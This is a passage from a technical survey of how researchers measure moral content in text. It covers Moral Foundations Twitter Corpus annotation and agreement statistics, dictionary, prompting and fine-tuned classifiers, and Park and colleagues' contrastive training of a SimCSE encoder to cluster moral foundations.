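Large closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost none of this in their ratings. Commercial sentence encoders did, and the one-way pattern is less reassuring for them. In an encoder from OpenAI, the line meant to capture grammar correlated at 0.68 with human moral ratings and only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. In one from Google, even the moral line partly tracked grammar, correlating at 0.53 with morality and 0.33 with grammar. An encoder can't be asked to reconsider which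 kind of "good" is meant. Anyone who compares texts by their position along such a line is comparing whatever mixture of morality and grammar it captures, and would be wise to test the line on sentences like these first.

### One score for different wrongs

Stealing money, eating humans and keeping a gun for self-defence all scored −0.7 on BERT's moral direction. A psychologist would separate them, because theft is a matter of fairness or property, cannibalism is a standard example of impurity, and the worry about a gun is that somebody will get hurt. The score reasonably reflects how much people disapprove, at least of the first two, but not why they disapprove.

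ICM has produced verdicts of the same kind. In the moral experiments, it labels claims about whether something is wrong, reasonable or polite as true or false. The sections of ETHICS on justice and duty come closer to separating moral concerns, but people sorted the scenarios into those sections beforehand. A model that gets 80% on the justice items has shown that it can tell reasonable claims about fairness from unreasonable ones, but it did not have to identify fairness as the issue.

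Hämmerl and colleagues came closest to testing separate moral concerns. They used the moral direction to score each item in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much weight a person gives each moral foundation. They first had to reword many items because the models handled negations and words with strong associations poorly. Even then, the averages for the five foundations did not follow the pattern of human respondents in any of the countries studied. The method may have been unsuited to the question, because the questionnaire measures how much a concern matters to someone, whereas the moral direction measures how good or bad a sentence sounds. Someone can care a great deal about loyalty and still find a particular betrayal fairly minor.

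Models may still represent the concerns separately elsewhere in their internal vectors, and both *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) report signs that they do, at least in part. A researcher could also use ICM with a different claim, such as "This sentence appeals to loyalty." The model might do well, or it might label the sentences by something more conspicuous, such as whether they sound left-wing or right-wing. But to write that prompt, the researcher would first have to decide that loyalty is one of the concerns worth asking about.

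## Turning a moral theory into training labels

A researcher can train a model on thousands of sentences that people have already labelled, instead of naming loyalty in a prompt. Someone has to decide whether each sentence counts as loyalty, and the theory gives little help with individual sentences. Park and colleagues define loyalty as support for putting one's inner circle first, but it isn't obvious whether a tweet thanking the fire brigade after a hurricane fits that definition.

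Researchers turn the definition into labelled data using word lists, written instructions, annotators and a rule for combining the annotators' answers. Each of these affects what the model learns, sometimes more than the definition does.

### Word lists

The oldest tool is a dictionary that lists words under moral categories. A program counts how many words from each list appear in a text. Zangari and colleagues report that the first Moral Foundations Dictionary, from 2009, has 324 words, about 32 for each moral element, and that version 2.0 has 2,014. To test version 2.0, its developers had people write essays of about 100 words and measured how often words from each list appeared. Provalis Research, which offers the dictionary for use with its text-analysis software, reports that the new lists were more valid on average than the old ones.

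Experts chose the words in both versions of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. A third dictionary, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, draws on crowdworkers' reactions to news articles. It gives each word a set of probabilities, whereas version 2.0 gives each word a single category. This approach arguably suits a theory of quick intuitions better.

Counting words is easy, and anyone can see which words produced a score. But a list with "murder" under harm will misclassify a tweet from someone who says they are going to murder a dog because it is too cute. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, and they had people read and label whole tweets instead. Their corpus is the main source of labelled data in this field.

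### The Twitter corpus

The corpus contains 35,108 English tweets on seven mostly American topics. Moral language was too rare for random sampling, even on these heated topics. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues chose a few seed words for each moral element, scored every tweet by its similarity to them, and kept the 500 highest-scoring tweets per element. They added 500 tweets with scores near the average. The corpus therefore probably contains more overt moral vocabulary than Twitter as a whole, and fewer tweets that only imply a moral point.

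At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet, and a few tweets had as many as eight. The annotators first decided whether the tweet had any moral content, then chose the moral element it fitted best, then added any others that applied. Their guide gave them anchor words for each element, such as "fair", "equal" and "justice" for fairness, and "nation", "family" and "solidarity" for loyalty. Individual words therefore influenced the labels both when the researchers picked the tweets and when the annotators read them.

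Hoover and colleagues asked annotators to rely mainly on what a tweet explicitly expresses and to be wary of guessing what its author meant. Their example is a person who calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. A secular liberal who says this is probably complaining about women's rights, which belongs under fairness, while a conservative Christian may be concerned about purity. An annotator usually knows nothing about the author, and so can't tell from the words alone which is meant.

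A label doesn't show whether the author approves of what it names, as with tweets that condemn cruelty. For example, the guide's sample entry gives the label "subversion" to a tweet whose author wants to be anarchy.

The table shows that the labels are distributed unevenly across topics. The counts come from *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023), which uses the corpus to compare topics.

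| Topic | Most common moral element | Rarest moral element | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | Harm (735) | Betrayal (40) | 1,744 |
| Black Lives Matter | Harm (1,037) | Purity (108) | 1,583 |
| Baltimore protests | Betrayal (621) | Authority (17) | 3,826 |
| 2016 presidential election | Cheating (620) | Betrayal (128) | 2,501 |
| Hurricane Sandy | Care (992) | Purity (56) | 1,313 |
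| #MeToo | Degradation (941) | Purity (173) | 1,565 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Harm (138) | Fairness (4) | 4,509 |

When Park and colleagues set aside 90% of the corpus to train their encoder, that part had 14,428 non-moral tweets and 698 with the label purity. A classifier that never predicted purity would be right about roughly 98% of these tweets. Researchers therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tweets a classifier labels as purity that really have that label) with recall (the share of the real purity tweets that it finds):

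$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A classifier that never predicts purity finds none of the purity tweets, so its F1 score for purity is 0. On the whole corpus, Hoover and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from the first dictionary and got an F1 of 0.30 for purity, with virtue and vice combined. Using version 2.0 of the dictionary raised this to 0.33, and a neural network that learned directly from the labelled tweets reached 0.41. All three methods did better on fairness, scoring 0.47, 0.61 and 0.70.

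### How far the annotators agreed

The 13 annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Ten described themselves as liberal to some degree and two as conservative. On a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 5, they gave care an average of 3.67 and purity 1.46. Hoover and colleagues expect an annotator's politics to matter more here than it would for restaurant reviews, and they published these details so that others could study the effect. Thirteen people are too few to separate politics from personal habit, though. (Any Western bias in the theory itself would come on top of this.)

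To measure agreement, Hoover and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators read 100 tweets and each marks five as purity, but only one tweet is on both lists. They agree on that tweet and on the 91 that neither marked, so $P_o$ is 0.92. If each had marked 5% of tweets at random, they would have agreed 90.5% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is then 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16.

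A second measure, PABAK, adjusts for how rare a label is. With two options it equals $2P_o - 1$, which gives 0.84 for the same two annotators. The two measures also differ widely in the corpus. For purity, kappa was between 0.10 and 0.28 depending on the topic, while PABAK was between 0.76 and 0.98. Hoover and colleagues conclude from the adjusted figures that agreement was reasonably high. That is true of the tweets as a whole, because the annotators agreed that nearly all of them were not about purity. But an encoder has to learn purity from the positive examples, and in the invented case only one of the nine tweets chosen by either annotator was chosen by both.

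Annotators agreed much more on some labels. Kappa was 0.64 for loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets. For whether a tweet was non-moral, it was 0.57 on the Baltimore protests but only 0.02 on All Lives Matter, which is hardly better than chance.

### Five annotators and one tweet

A training set usually needs one final answer per tweet, so researchers need a rule for combining the annotators' answers. Hoover and colleagues kept a label if at least half of a tweet's annotators had chosen it. If no moral label reached that threshold, they treated the tweet as non-moral.

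Suppose five annotators read this invented tweet: "We promised these refugees safety, then shut the door on them. Shameful."

| Annotator | Labels chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | Harm, cheating |
| 2 | Betrayal |
| 3 | Harm, betrayal |
| 4 | Cheating |
| 5 | Non-moral |

Harm, cheating and betrayal each get two votes from the tweet's five annotators, but a label needs three. The tweet therefore enters the training data as non-moral, although four of the five saw a moral appeal in it. Without the fifth annotator, two votes out of four would have been enough, and the tweet would have had all three moral labels. Ties like this are common. Most of the election tweets had four annotators, and among the labels given to election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% were chosen by exactly half of them. For #MeToo tweets, the figure was 63%.

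The 14,428 non-moral tweets in Park and colleagues' training data can therefore include both tweets that nobody found moral and tweets whose moral meaning people disputed. An encoder trained on the final labels can't distinguish the two. The labels also don't show how close the vote was, so a tweet that three out of five people put under harm gets the same label as one that all five did.

Training on every annotator's answer would preserve the split. Classifiers of this kind usually learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. If $q$ is the target for a label and $p$ is the probability the model gives it, the loss is

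$$L(p) = -\,q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. With majority vote, the target for betrayal in the refugee tweet is 0, so training pushes the model towards certainty that betrayal is absent. With the share of votes as the target, $q$ is 0.4, and the model learns to expect that about two readers in five will see a betrayal.

Shares still don't show which annotator gave which answer. A model with a separate output for each annotator could learn, for example, that one tends to see broken promises as betrayal and another as cheating. This needs many tweets per annotator, and it would still describe only 13 students. But it would treat their disagreement as information, much as Hoover and colleagues do. They argue that weak consensus may mean the link between a tweet and a foundation is weak or even illusory, and that training annotators until they agree would only hide this.

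### Why labels travel badly

Labels from one source often work poorly on another, sometimes because the categories differ. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus has 16,123 comments from 12 forums on American politics, French politics and everyday life. Its annotators did not label virtues and vices separately, but they split fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve). Training on this corpus together with one that uses different categories requires merging categories until they match, usually into the five foundations, which loses distinctions that the annotators of each corpus made.

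People express the same moral categories differently from one topic to another. Liscio and colleagues developed a method called Tomea to measure these differences. They trained a BERT classifier for each of the seven Twitter topics and calculated how much each word contributed to each moral label.

They did this with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a word over all combinations of the other words. For example, given the text "protect equality", a classifier might assign fairness a probability of 0.1 with neither word, 0.2 with "protect" alone, 0.6 with "equality" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "equality" raises the probability by 0.5 if "protect" is absent and by 0.7 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The value for "protect", calculated the same way, is 0.2. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

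Adding up these values over all the tweets on a topic gives each word an overall impact on each moral element. Liscio and colleagues put the impacts on a common scale and compared topics $A$ and $B$ using the $n$ words they share:

$$m_k = \frac{\|\mathbf{i}_{A,k} - \mathbf{i}_{B,k}\|}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10} m_k^2}$$

The vectors $\mathbf{i}_{A,k}$ and $\mathbf{i}_{B,k}$ hold the shared words' impacts on moral element $k$, and $d$ combines the ten elements into one distance between the topics.

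All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter were one of the closest pairs of topics. "Equality" was a strong sign of fairness in both, with impacts of 21.9 and 27.7. But "treason" had an impact on betrayal of only 2.6 in the All Lives Matter tweets, compared with 24.6 in the Black Lives Matter tweets. The two topics differed most on subversion. Its strongest words included "overthrow" and "mayhem" in the All Lives Matter tweets, and "encourage" and "defiance" in the Black Lives Matter tweets, where many users supported it. A classifier that learned subversion from one set of tweets would therefore rely on the wrong words in the other.

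Classifiers also tended to do worse on topics more distant from the one they were trained for, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and F1. This may partly reflect shared vocabulary, because dividing by $n$ makes the distance smaller for topics that share more words. If each word's impact differs by about 1, then 1,000 shared words give a distance of 0.032 and 4,000 give 0.016. Each classifier had also trained on the other six topics before its own, so it would probably do worse on a topic it had never seen than on these.

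Liscio and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the ten highest-impact words for a moral element on three topics, and asked which of two topics was more like the third. The workers' answers correlated with Tomea's distances at 0.74 for fairness and −0.05 for purity. The number of labels for an element was only weakly related to how closely people's answers matched Tomea's distances, so the small number of purity labels in the corpus doesn't explain the difference well.

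### Letting a model do the labelling

A large language model can label text from a prompt, without training on labelled examples. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 datasets covering four theories: Moral Foundations Theory, Schwartz's values, morality as cooperation, and the philosopher Bernard Gert's common morality, a list of ten rules such as "do not deceive". The tests mainly used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

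Asking about all five foundations in one prompt worked better than asking about each separately. On the Reddit corpus, the single prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. To find out why, Chen and colleagues returned to separate prompts but listed in each one which of the other four foundations the model had already found. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model seems to use one label as evidence about the others.

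The categories overlap even in the questionnaires that psychologists wrote to measure them separately. Chen and colleagues' method assigned more than one category to 4 of 30 items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, 12 of 42 in the cooperation questionnaire and 17 of 40 in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. One item is about whether the first principle of government should be to treat everyone fairly, and the model labelled it as authority as well as fairness. The mention of government and laws may be the only reason for the authority label, but a human annotator could easily label the item the same way.

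Adding definitions of the five foundations to the prompt did not significantly improve the results, presumably because the model's training data already included a good deal about Moral Foundations Theory. Definitions did seem to help with morality as cooperation, a theory people write about less. For that theory, the prompt with definitions gave the best results on four of the seven domains.

The main alternative to prompting is to train a model on labelled text. Mformer is a set of five encoders, one per foundation, trained on the Twitter and Reddit corpora and on news articles. CHARM, the system from Fu and Rizoiu that draws on the theory of morality as cooperation, starts with Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. It learns the five foundations from 3,245 tweets in four languages and 30% of Mformer's training data. In the tweets, annotators had also marked hate speech and the words that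 justified each moral label. A second stage of training uses these extra annotations to help predict the ten moral elements.

The table gives each method's AUC, then its F1. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random text with the label above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. CHARM and Mformer were trained on the first three sources but not on the others.

| Source of the texts | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa prompt |
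|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| Reddit | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.48 |
| News | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.37 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.49 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.76 / 0.52 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.51 |
| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.96 / 0.69 |
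| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.36 |

Training clearly helps on familiar sources such as Twitter, where Mformer's F1 is 0.20 higher than the prompt's. On unfamiliar sources, the prompt usually matches or beats Mformer and is about even with CHARM. Chen and colleagues found the same when they trained GPT-4o-mini itself on 30,000 labelled examples. Across four new datasets and five foundations, the untrained model with the right prompt did best in 12 of the 20 cases. Training on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than prompting alone.

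CHARM's success on new sources comes partly from the rival theory. CHARM gets its scores for that theory's seven cooperative domains from a dictionary tool like the one *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* provides. When Fu and Rizoiu removed those scores, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on the debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the vignettes, so word lists are evidently still useful when combined with other information.

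All three methods rank texts fairly well but are less good at deciding which ones should get a label. On the Instagram comments, CHARM has an AUC of 0.82 but an F1 of 0.38. A researcher can probably use averages over many texts to tell whether one politician appeals to loyalty more than another, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a single text's label without checking it.

Newer models would probably beat GPT-4o-mini on these datasets, but annotator disagreement limits how high any model can score. The prompt's best AUC was on the vignettes, where psychologists had written each scenario to violate one particular foundation. The labels in the other datasets are less certain. For example, one rule about chatbot replies is that people should be free to choose their preferred relationships. The model marked this as an appeal to liberty, Haidt's suggested sixth foundation, but the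 human annotators had not, so its answer counted as a mistake.

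## Training an encoder to separate moral foundations

Park and colleagues used the labels of the Twitter corpus to rearrange an encoder's embedding space so that a tweet's position would show which moral elements it appeals to. They also wanted to know whether the labels were necessary, because Schramowski and colleagues had found a line from "don't" to "do" in an encoder with no moral training. Such an encoder might also already place each of the ten moral elements in its own region.

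They compared three encoders, all built on SimCSE and the larger version of BERT. The off-the-shelf encoder was supervised SimCSE as its developers released it. The other two were trained further on 90% of the corpus, one without labels and one with them.

### One right answer among many

Contrastive training resembles a multiple-choice test. The encoder turns a batch of sentences into vectors, and for each sentence it has to pick out the right partner from all the candidates in the batch. In the unsupervised version, which Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) introduced in *SimCSE*, the partner is a second copy of the same sentence. Dropout gives the two copies slightly different vectors, $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_i'$. The loss for sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ is

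$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\,\mathbf{h}_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\,\mathbf{h}_j')/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the encoder picks the right copy, and the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1. The temperature, $\tau$, sets how much small differences in similarity matter.

The small random difference between the copies is essential. Gao and colleagues trained the encoder on a million Wikipedia sentences and compared its similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. The correlation was 0.825 with ordinary dropout, 0.759 when they deleted a word from one copy instead, and 0.436 when both copies had the same dropout pattern and so the same vector.

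This loss never brings two different sentences together. If a tweet about equal pay and a tweet about equal chances for refugees are in the same batch, each counts as a wrong answer for the other, and training pushes them apart just as it would a tweet about equal pay and one about the weather.

The supervised version replaces the copy with a sentence somebody chose. Each training example is a triple: a reference, a positive that should end up near it, and a negative that should end up far from it.

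$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\,\mathbf{h}_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\,\mathbf{h}_j^+)/\tau}+e^{\cos(\mathbf{h}_i,\,\mathbf{h}_j^-)/\tau}\right)}$$

Suppose the temperature is 0.05 and the reference in a triple has a similarity of 0.6 with the positive and 0.5 with the negative. Dividing by the temperature gives 12 and 10, so the probability of picking the positive is $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{10})$, or 0.881, and the loss is 0.127. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.000006. If the similarities were 0.5 with the positive and 0.6 with the negative, the loss would be 2.127. Training therefore concentrates on triples in which the negative is nearly as close as the positive, or closer, and well-separated triples have almost no effect. Park and colleagues tried several temperatures and chose 0.1 for the supervised version. At that temperature,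 similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.313, so such a triple continues to affect training for longer.

The researchers used batches of 32 triples, so each reference has 64 candidates, of which one is right. The other 63 are its own negative and the 62 positives and negatives of the other triples, and the loss treats all of these as wrong, whatever their labels. About one in six of the moral labels in the training data is harm, so a harm tweet will usually share a batch with several other harm tweets, and the loss will push it away from all of them except its own positive. With only ten moral elements, this works against the clusters the researchers wanted, though it hardly matters for SimCSE's usual training data, where two random sentences are seldom similar in meaning. The clusters form anyway because the positives are chosen to share the reference's label, so training consistently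 pulls tweets with the same label together.

### Opposite and outside

A positive is a tweet with the same labels as the reference. A tweet can differ from the reference in more than one way, so choosing negatives requires a further rule. Park and colleagues used two, each on half of the training data. Their example is a reference with the labels harm and betrayal. The tweets below are invented.

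| Role | Labels | Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Harm, betrayal | They left their own wounded soldiers behind to be tortured. |
| Positive | Harm, betrayal | Her brothers sold her out and let the gang beat her. |
| Negative, "opposite" rule | Care, loyalty | We carried our injured teammates home and sat with them all night. |
| Negative, "outside" rule | Cheating, purity | A man who fiddles his taxes has no business in a holy place. |

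Under the opposite rule, the negative comes from the other side of the same foundations. It can share much of the reference's subject matter (both tweets above are about injured comrades), so the encoder can't rely on topic and has to represent whether someone upheld the value or violated it. This rule alone would do little to separate harm from cheating. Under the outside rule, the negative comes from other foundations and may be on either side, so the encoder has to represent which concern is at stake. Used alone, this rule would do little to separate harm from care.

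Where possible, they chose negatives with more of the wanted labels, preferring a tweet labelled with both care and loyalty to one labelled with care alone. No tweet appeared in more than one triple. When suitable tweets ran out, they used non-moral ones instead, sometimes as positives. This pulls a moral tweet towards a non-moral one, which can only have blurred the result. The final set had 5,304 triples drawn from 29,147 training tweets. Most of the tweets they left out were non-moral. Training on the set took about four minutes.

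The choice of rules depends on the moral theory. Moral Foundations Theory pairs each virtue with a vice, and the opposite rule needs those pairs. Curry's seven cooperative domains would suggest different pairs, and the rule would not apply to a theory with no opposites. Fu and Rizoiu keep the distinction between foundations separate from the distinction between virtue and vice by freezing the part of their model that recognises foundations before they train the model to tell virtue from vice.

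### Clusters with labels and none without

To plot the result, Park and colleagues reduced the 1,024 dimensions to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. With the off-the-shelf encoder, tweets about different moral elements were mixed together, and they stayed mixed after training without labels. After training with labels, each element formed a visible cluster. The virtues were on one side of the plot and the vices on the other, often with a virtue roughly mirroring its own vice. Non-moral tweets were scattered across the plot, most densely between the two sides.

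The same clusters appeared in the training tweets and in the 10% of tweets that the researchers had held back. The held-back tweets are the better test, because the encoder had learned to produce the clusters in the training tweets. UMAP can exaggerate gaps, but Park (2023) found a similar though less clean separation with PCA in *Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning*, the master's thesis behind the paper. This suggests that UMAP did not create the separation.

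The researchers tested the encoder numerically on single words from version 2.0 of the Moral Foundations Dictionary, none of which had been training examples. They used the K-means algorithm to sort the words' vectors into a chosen number of groups, $K$, and compared the groups with the dictionary's ten lists. One of their two measures was purity, called "cluster purity" here to avoid confusion with the moral foundation of the same name. It is the share of all words that belong to the most common list in their group. If a group contains 70 harm words and 30 cheating words, 70 of its 100 words count towards cluster purity.

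The other measure, the silhouette score, ignores the lists and asks whether the groups are distinct. If $a$ is a word's average distance from the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Scores run from −1 to 1, and a group of tight, well-separated points scores close to 1.

| Encoder | Cluster purity, 10 groups | Silhouette, 10 groups | Number of groups with the best silhouette |
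|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 0.56 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Trained without labels | 0.45 | 0.03 | 15 |
| Trained with labels | 0.71 | 0.14 | 9 |

When the encoder is trained with labels, about 70% of words fall into a group where their own list is the most common. The best number of groups is nine, close to the theory's ten elements. For the encoder trained without labels, the best number is 15, but that was the largest number tested, so probably no grouping stood out.

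The silhouette scores are low throughout. A score of 0.14 means that a word is only about 16% further from the nearest other group than from its own. Park and colleagues attribute the low scores to the number of dimensions, and distances do tend to become more similar when there are many. Even so, the clusters are best thought of as dense areas in a continuous cloud. A researcher who uses the space to assign a sentence to a single moral element will often be choosing between two that are almost equally close.

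Park and colleagues attribute the off-the-shelf encoder's tendency toward two groups to the distinction between dos and don'ts that Schramowski and colleagues found. The similarities Park and colleagues report for tweets support this explanation. In the off-the-shelf encoder, the average similarity between two different elements is 0.19 if both are virtues or both are vices, and 0.13 if one is a virtue and the other a vice. In the encoder trained without labels, the averages are 0.21 and 0.20, so the distinction nearly disappears. That encoder started from a different version of SimCSE, which had not been trained on the inference labels. Hämmerl and colleagues had reported that the moral direction in English barely appeared before training on such labels.

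### What the training did not ask for

Training on the triples rewarded the encoder for forming the clusters. Any structure between the clusters is more interesting, because some of it was not rewarded. The table gives the average cosine similarity between training tweets with the labels shown.

| Pair of labels | Off the shelf | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
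| Purity and purity | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Degradation and degradation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Care and purity | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Betrayal and subversion | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Fairness and cheating | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Fairness and harm | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The high figures in the top two rows are expected, because the loss trains for them. Care and purity belong to different foundations, so the outside rule sometimes used one as the negative for the other. Yet tweets about care and purity ended up closer together than two tweets about degradation, as did tweets about betrayal and subversion.

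Park and colleagues looked for words that the tweets had in common. "God" was frequent in both care and purity tweets, especially those about Hurricane Sandy, in which people prayed for the victims. "Obama" and "protest" were frequent in both betrayal and subversion tweets, many of them from the two sets about All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter. This suggests that the foundations in each pair are close because of the events people were tweeting about, and a corpus on other topics might put care next to a different foundation.

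The dictionary words allow a rough check, since individual words are not tied to a particular hurricane or president. In the off-the-shelf encoder, the care and purity words had a similarity of 0.19, slightly below the 0.20 for care and loyalty, so the pair was not unusually close. But betrayal and subversion had a similarity of 0.33, the highest of any two different elements, so their closeness in the tweets is probably not only due to Obama. Turning on one's group and defying its leaders are similar acts, and ordinary language may well describe them in similar words. Overlapping labels may also have raised the similarity of both pairs in the tweets, since a tweet labelled with both care and purity counts on both sides of the average.

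The same table of similarities shows that the trained space does not follow the usual division into individualizing and binding foundations, though the researchers don't discuss this. Care is less similar to fairness (0.25) than to authority (0.35), loyalty (0.41) or purity (0.50), and fairness is closest to authority (0.43). The division describes which concerns the same people tend to endorse, and a person can hold two concerns without expressing both in the same tweet, so this result doesn't refute it. But the distances in this space shouldn't be taken to show how the foundations are related in people's minds.

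Virtues are more similar on average to their own vices (0.30) than to the vices of other foundations (0.14), even though the opposite rule deliberately pushes pairs such as care and harm apart. Fairness and cheating tweets presumably share so much vocabulary about equality and justice that the encoder could only partly separate them. This similarity could help someone find every tweet about fairness, whichever side it takes, but it causes errors in identifying which side a tweet takes.

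One of the misread tweets in Park's thesis is an example. Its writer refuses to obey Putin, and annotators labelled it "subversion", but the encoder's vectors led to the label "authority". A close neighbour in the embedding space, with a similarity of 0.91, was a tweet promising to obey Trump. The encoder seems to have given more weight to the shared word "obey" than to "don't", much as encoders without moral training do.

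### Whether the labels were necessary

Park and colleagues conclude that self-supervised learning is not enough for a pluralist account of morality and that human labels are essential. Their results support the narrower claim that labels were necessary to make these ten categories the most prominent structure in this encoder, when the alternative was this kind of unsupervised training.

The dropout loss was a weak alternative because it rewards an encoder for recognising a sentence among others, but doesn't train it to group sentences by anything, moral or not, beyond what it had already learned. Park's thesis has the clearest evidence of how little this loss did. Park froze each encoder and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on its vectors to test whether some information could be read from them.

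The probe was trained on four fifths of the held-back tweets and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until each fifth had been the test set once. The table gives micro and macro F1 scores. Micro F1 pools all labelling decisions, so the many non-moral tweets dominate it, while macro F1 weights all labels equally.

| Encoder | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised SimCSE, as released | 0.58 | 0.37 |
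| The same, after training on tweets without labels | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Supervised SimCSE, as released | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| The same, after training on tweets with moral labels | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| BERT, with all its layers trained on the probe's tweets only | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| BERT, with all its layers trained on both sets of tweets | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Training on 29,147 tweets without labels made practically no difference. In the dictionary test, cluster purity was 0.56 for the off-the-shelf encoder and 0.45 for the one trained without labels, but the two had different starting points, so the gap doesn't show that unlabelled training made the encoder worse.

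The off-the-shelf encoder had also been trained on human labels, in its case for inference, which may explain its slight lead over the released unsupervised version. The comparison therefore covers encoders trained with moral labels, with inference labels and without labels.

Clusters are also a demanding test of what an encoder has learned, because a vector can contain information that isn't the main factor in which vectors are close. Even with the encoder trained without labels, the probe recognised care with an F1 of 0.57, although it reached only 0.17 for betrayal and 0.14 for purity. Vecerdea, Murukannaiah and Liscio got much better results with the same corpus in *Moral Embeddings*. They trained a small neural network on vectors from a frozen version of S-BERT that had learned from human ratings of sentence similarity, and reached a macro F1 of 0.58. Training the encoder itself on moral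 labels, with a loss that also used triples, raised it to 0.63.

A gain of 5 points is much smaller than the 17 points that moral labels added in the table above. Vecerdea and colleagues used a different encoder, a classifier with two layers instead of one, and far more labelled tweets to train it, so it is hard to say which of these explains the smaller gain. But much of what a classifier needs to tell loyalty from fairness was evidently in the vectors before anyone trained them on morality, although finding it still required labels.

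All of these results come from one corpus, and the held-back tweets covered the same seven topics as the training tweets. To test the encoder on a new topic, Vecerdea and colleagues trained it on six topics, then fitted and tested the classifier on the seventh. Macro F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.57 for All Lives Matter, stayed at 0.76 for Black Lives Matter, and fell slightly for the other five, so on average the moral training did not help. The encoder may have learned how people express betrayal in arguments about the police, for example, rather than betrayal in general. That would fit the differences between topics that Liscio and colleagues measured.

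The labels limit what can be concluded from the probe's scores. For the encoder with moral training, about half of the probe's errors were moral tweets that it labelled non-moral or left unlabelled, and another 31% were non-moral tweets that it labelled moral. One of these supposedly non-moral tweets said that nobody deserves the cruelty and violence in the world, and the probe labelled it harm. Three annotators had each given it a different moral label, so the majority rule made it non-moral and the probe's reasonable answer counted as an error.

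Park and colleagues also chose their training settings, including the temperature, by comparing probe scores on the held-back tweets, so those tweets were no longer strictly unseen. This could have raised the scores a little, though hardly enough to explain a 17-point difference.

Model size may matter most. The larger BERT has about 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a failure to find moral clusters in it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters distinguish the foundations after ordinary pretraining.

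### Checking a theory against its own dictionary

Park and colleagues describe version 2.0 of the dictionary as independent of their training data. It is independent in the sense that different people compiled it for a different purpose, and it lists single words rather than tweets. An encoder that had only memorised tweets would have done badly on it, so a cluster purity of 0.71 is decent evidence that the training carried over to new text.

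The word list isn't independent of moral foundations theory. Its compilers had help from the people who developed the theory, and they sorted the words into the theory's ten elements. Hoover and colleagues had already brought the same vocabulary into the corpus through their seed words and anchor words. An encoder that learns from tweets chosen and labelled with these words, and then groups similar words together, has reproduced the theory's vocabulary.

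If another team labelled the same tweets with Curry's seven domains, trained an encoder on them and tested it on a dictionary of cooperative morality, it would very likely find clusters too, with a best number of groups near seven. Both teams could report success, so the results would give no reason to prefer one theory to the other. Choosing between them requires a test that doesn't depend on either theory. For instance, researchers could ask people who have never heard of either theory to sort tweets by moral similarity, and see which encoder's distances better match how people sorted them.

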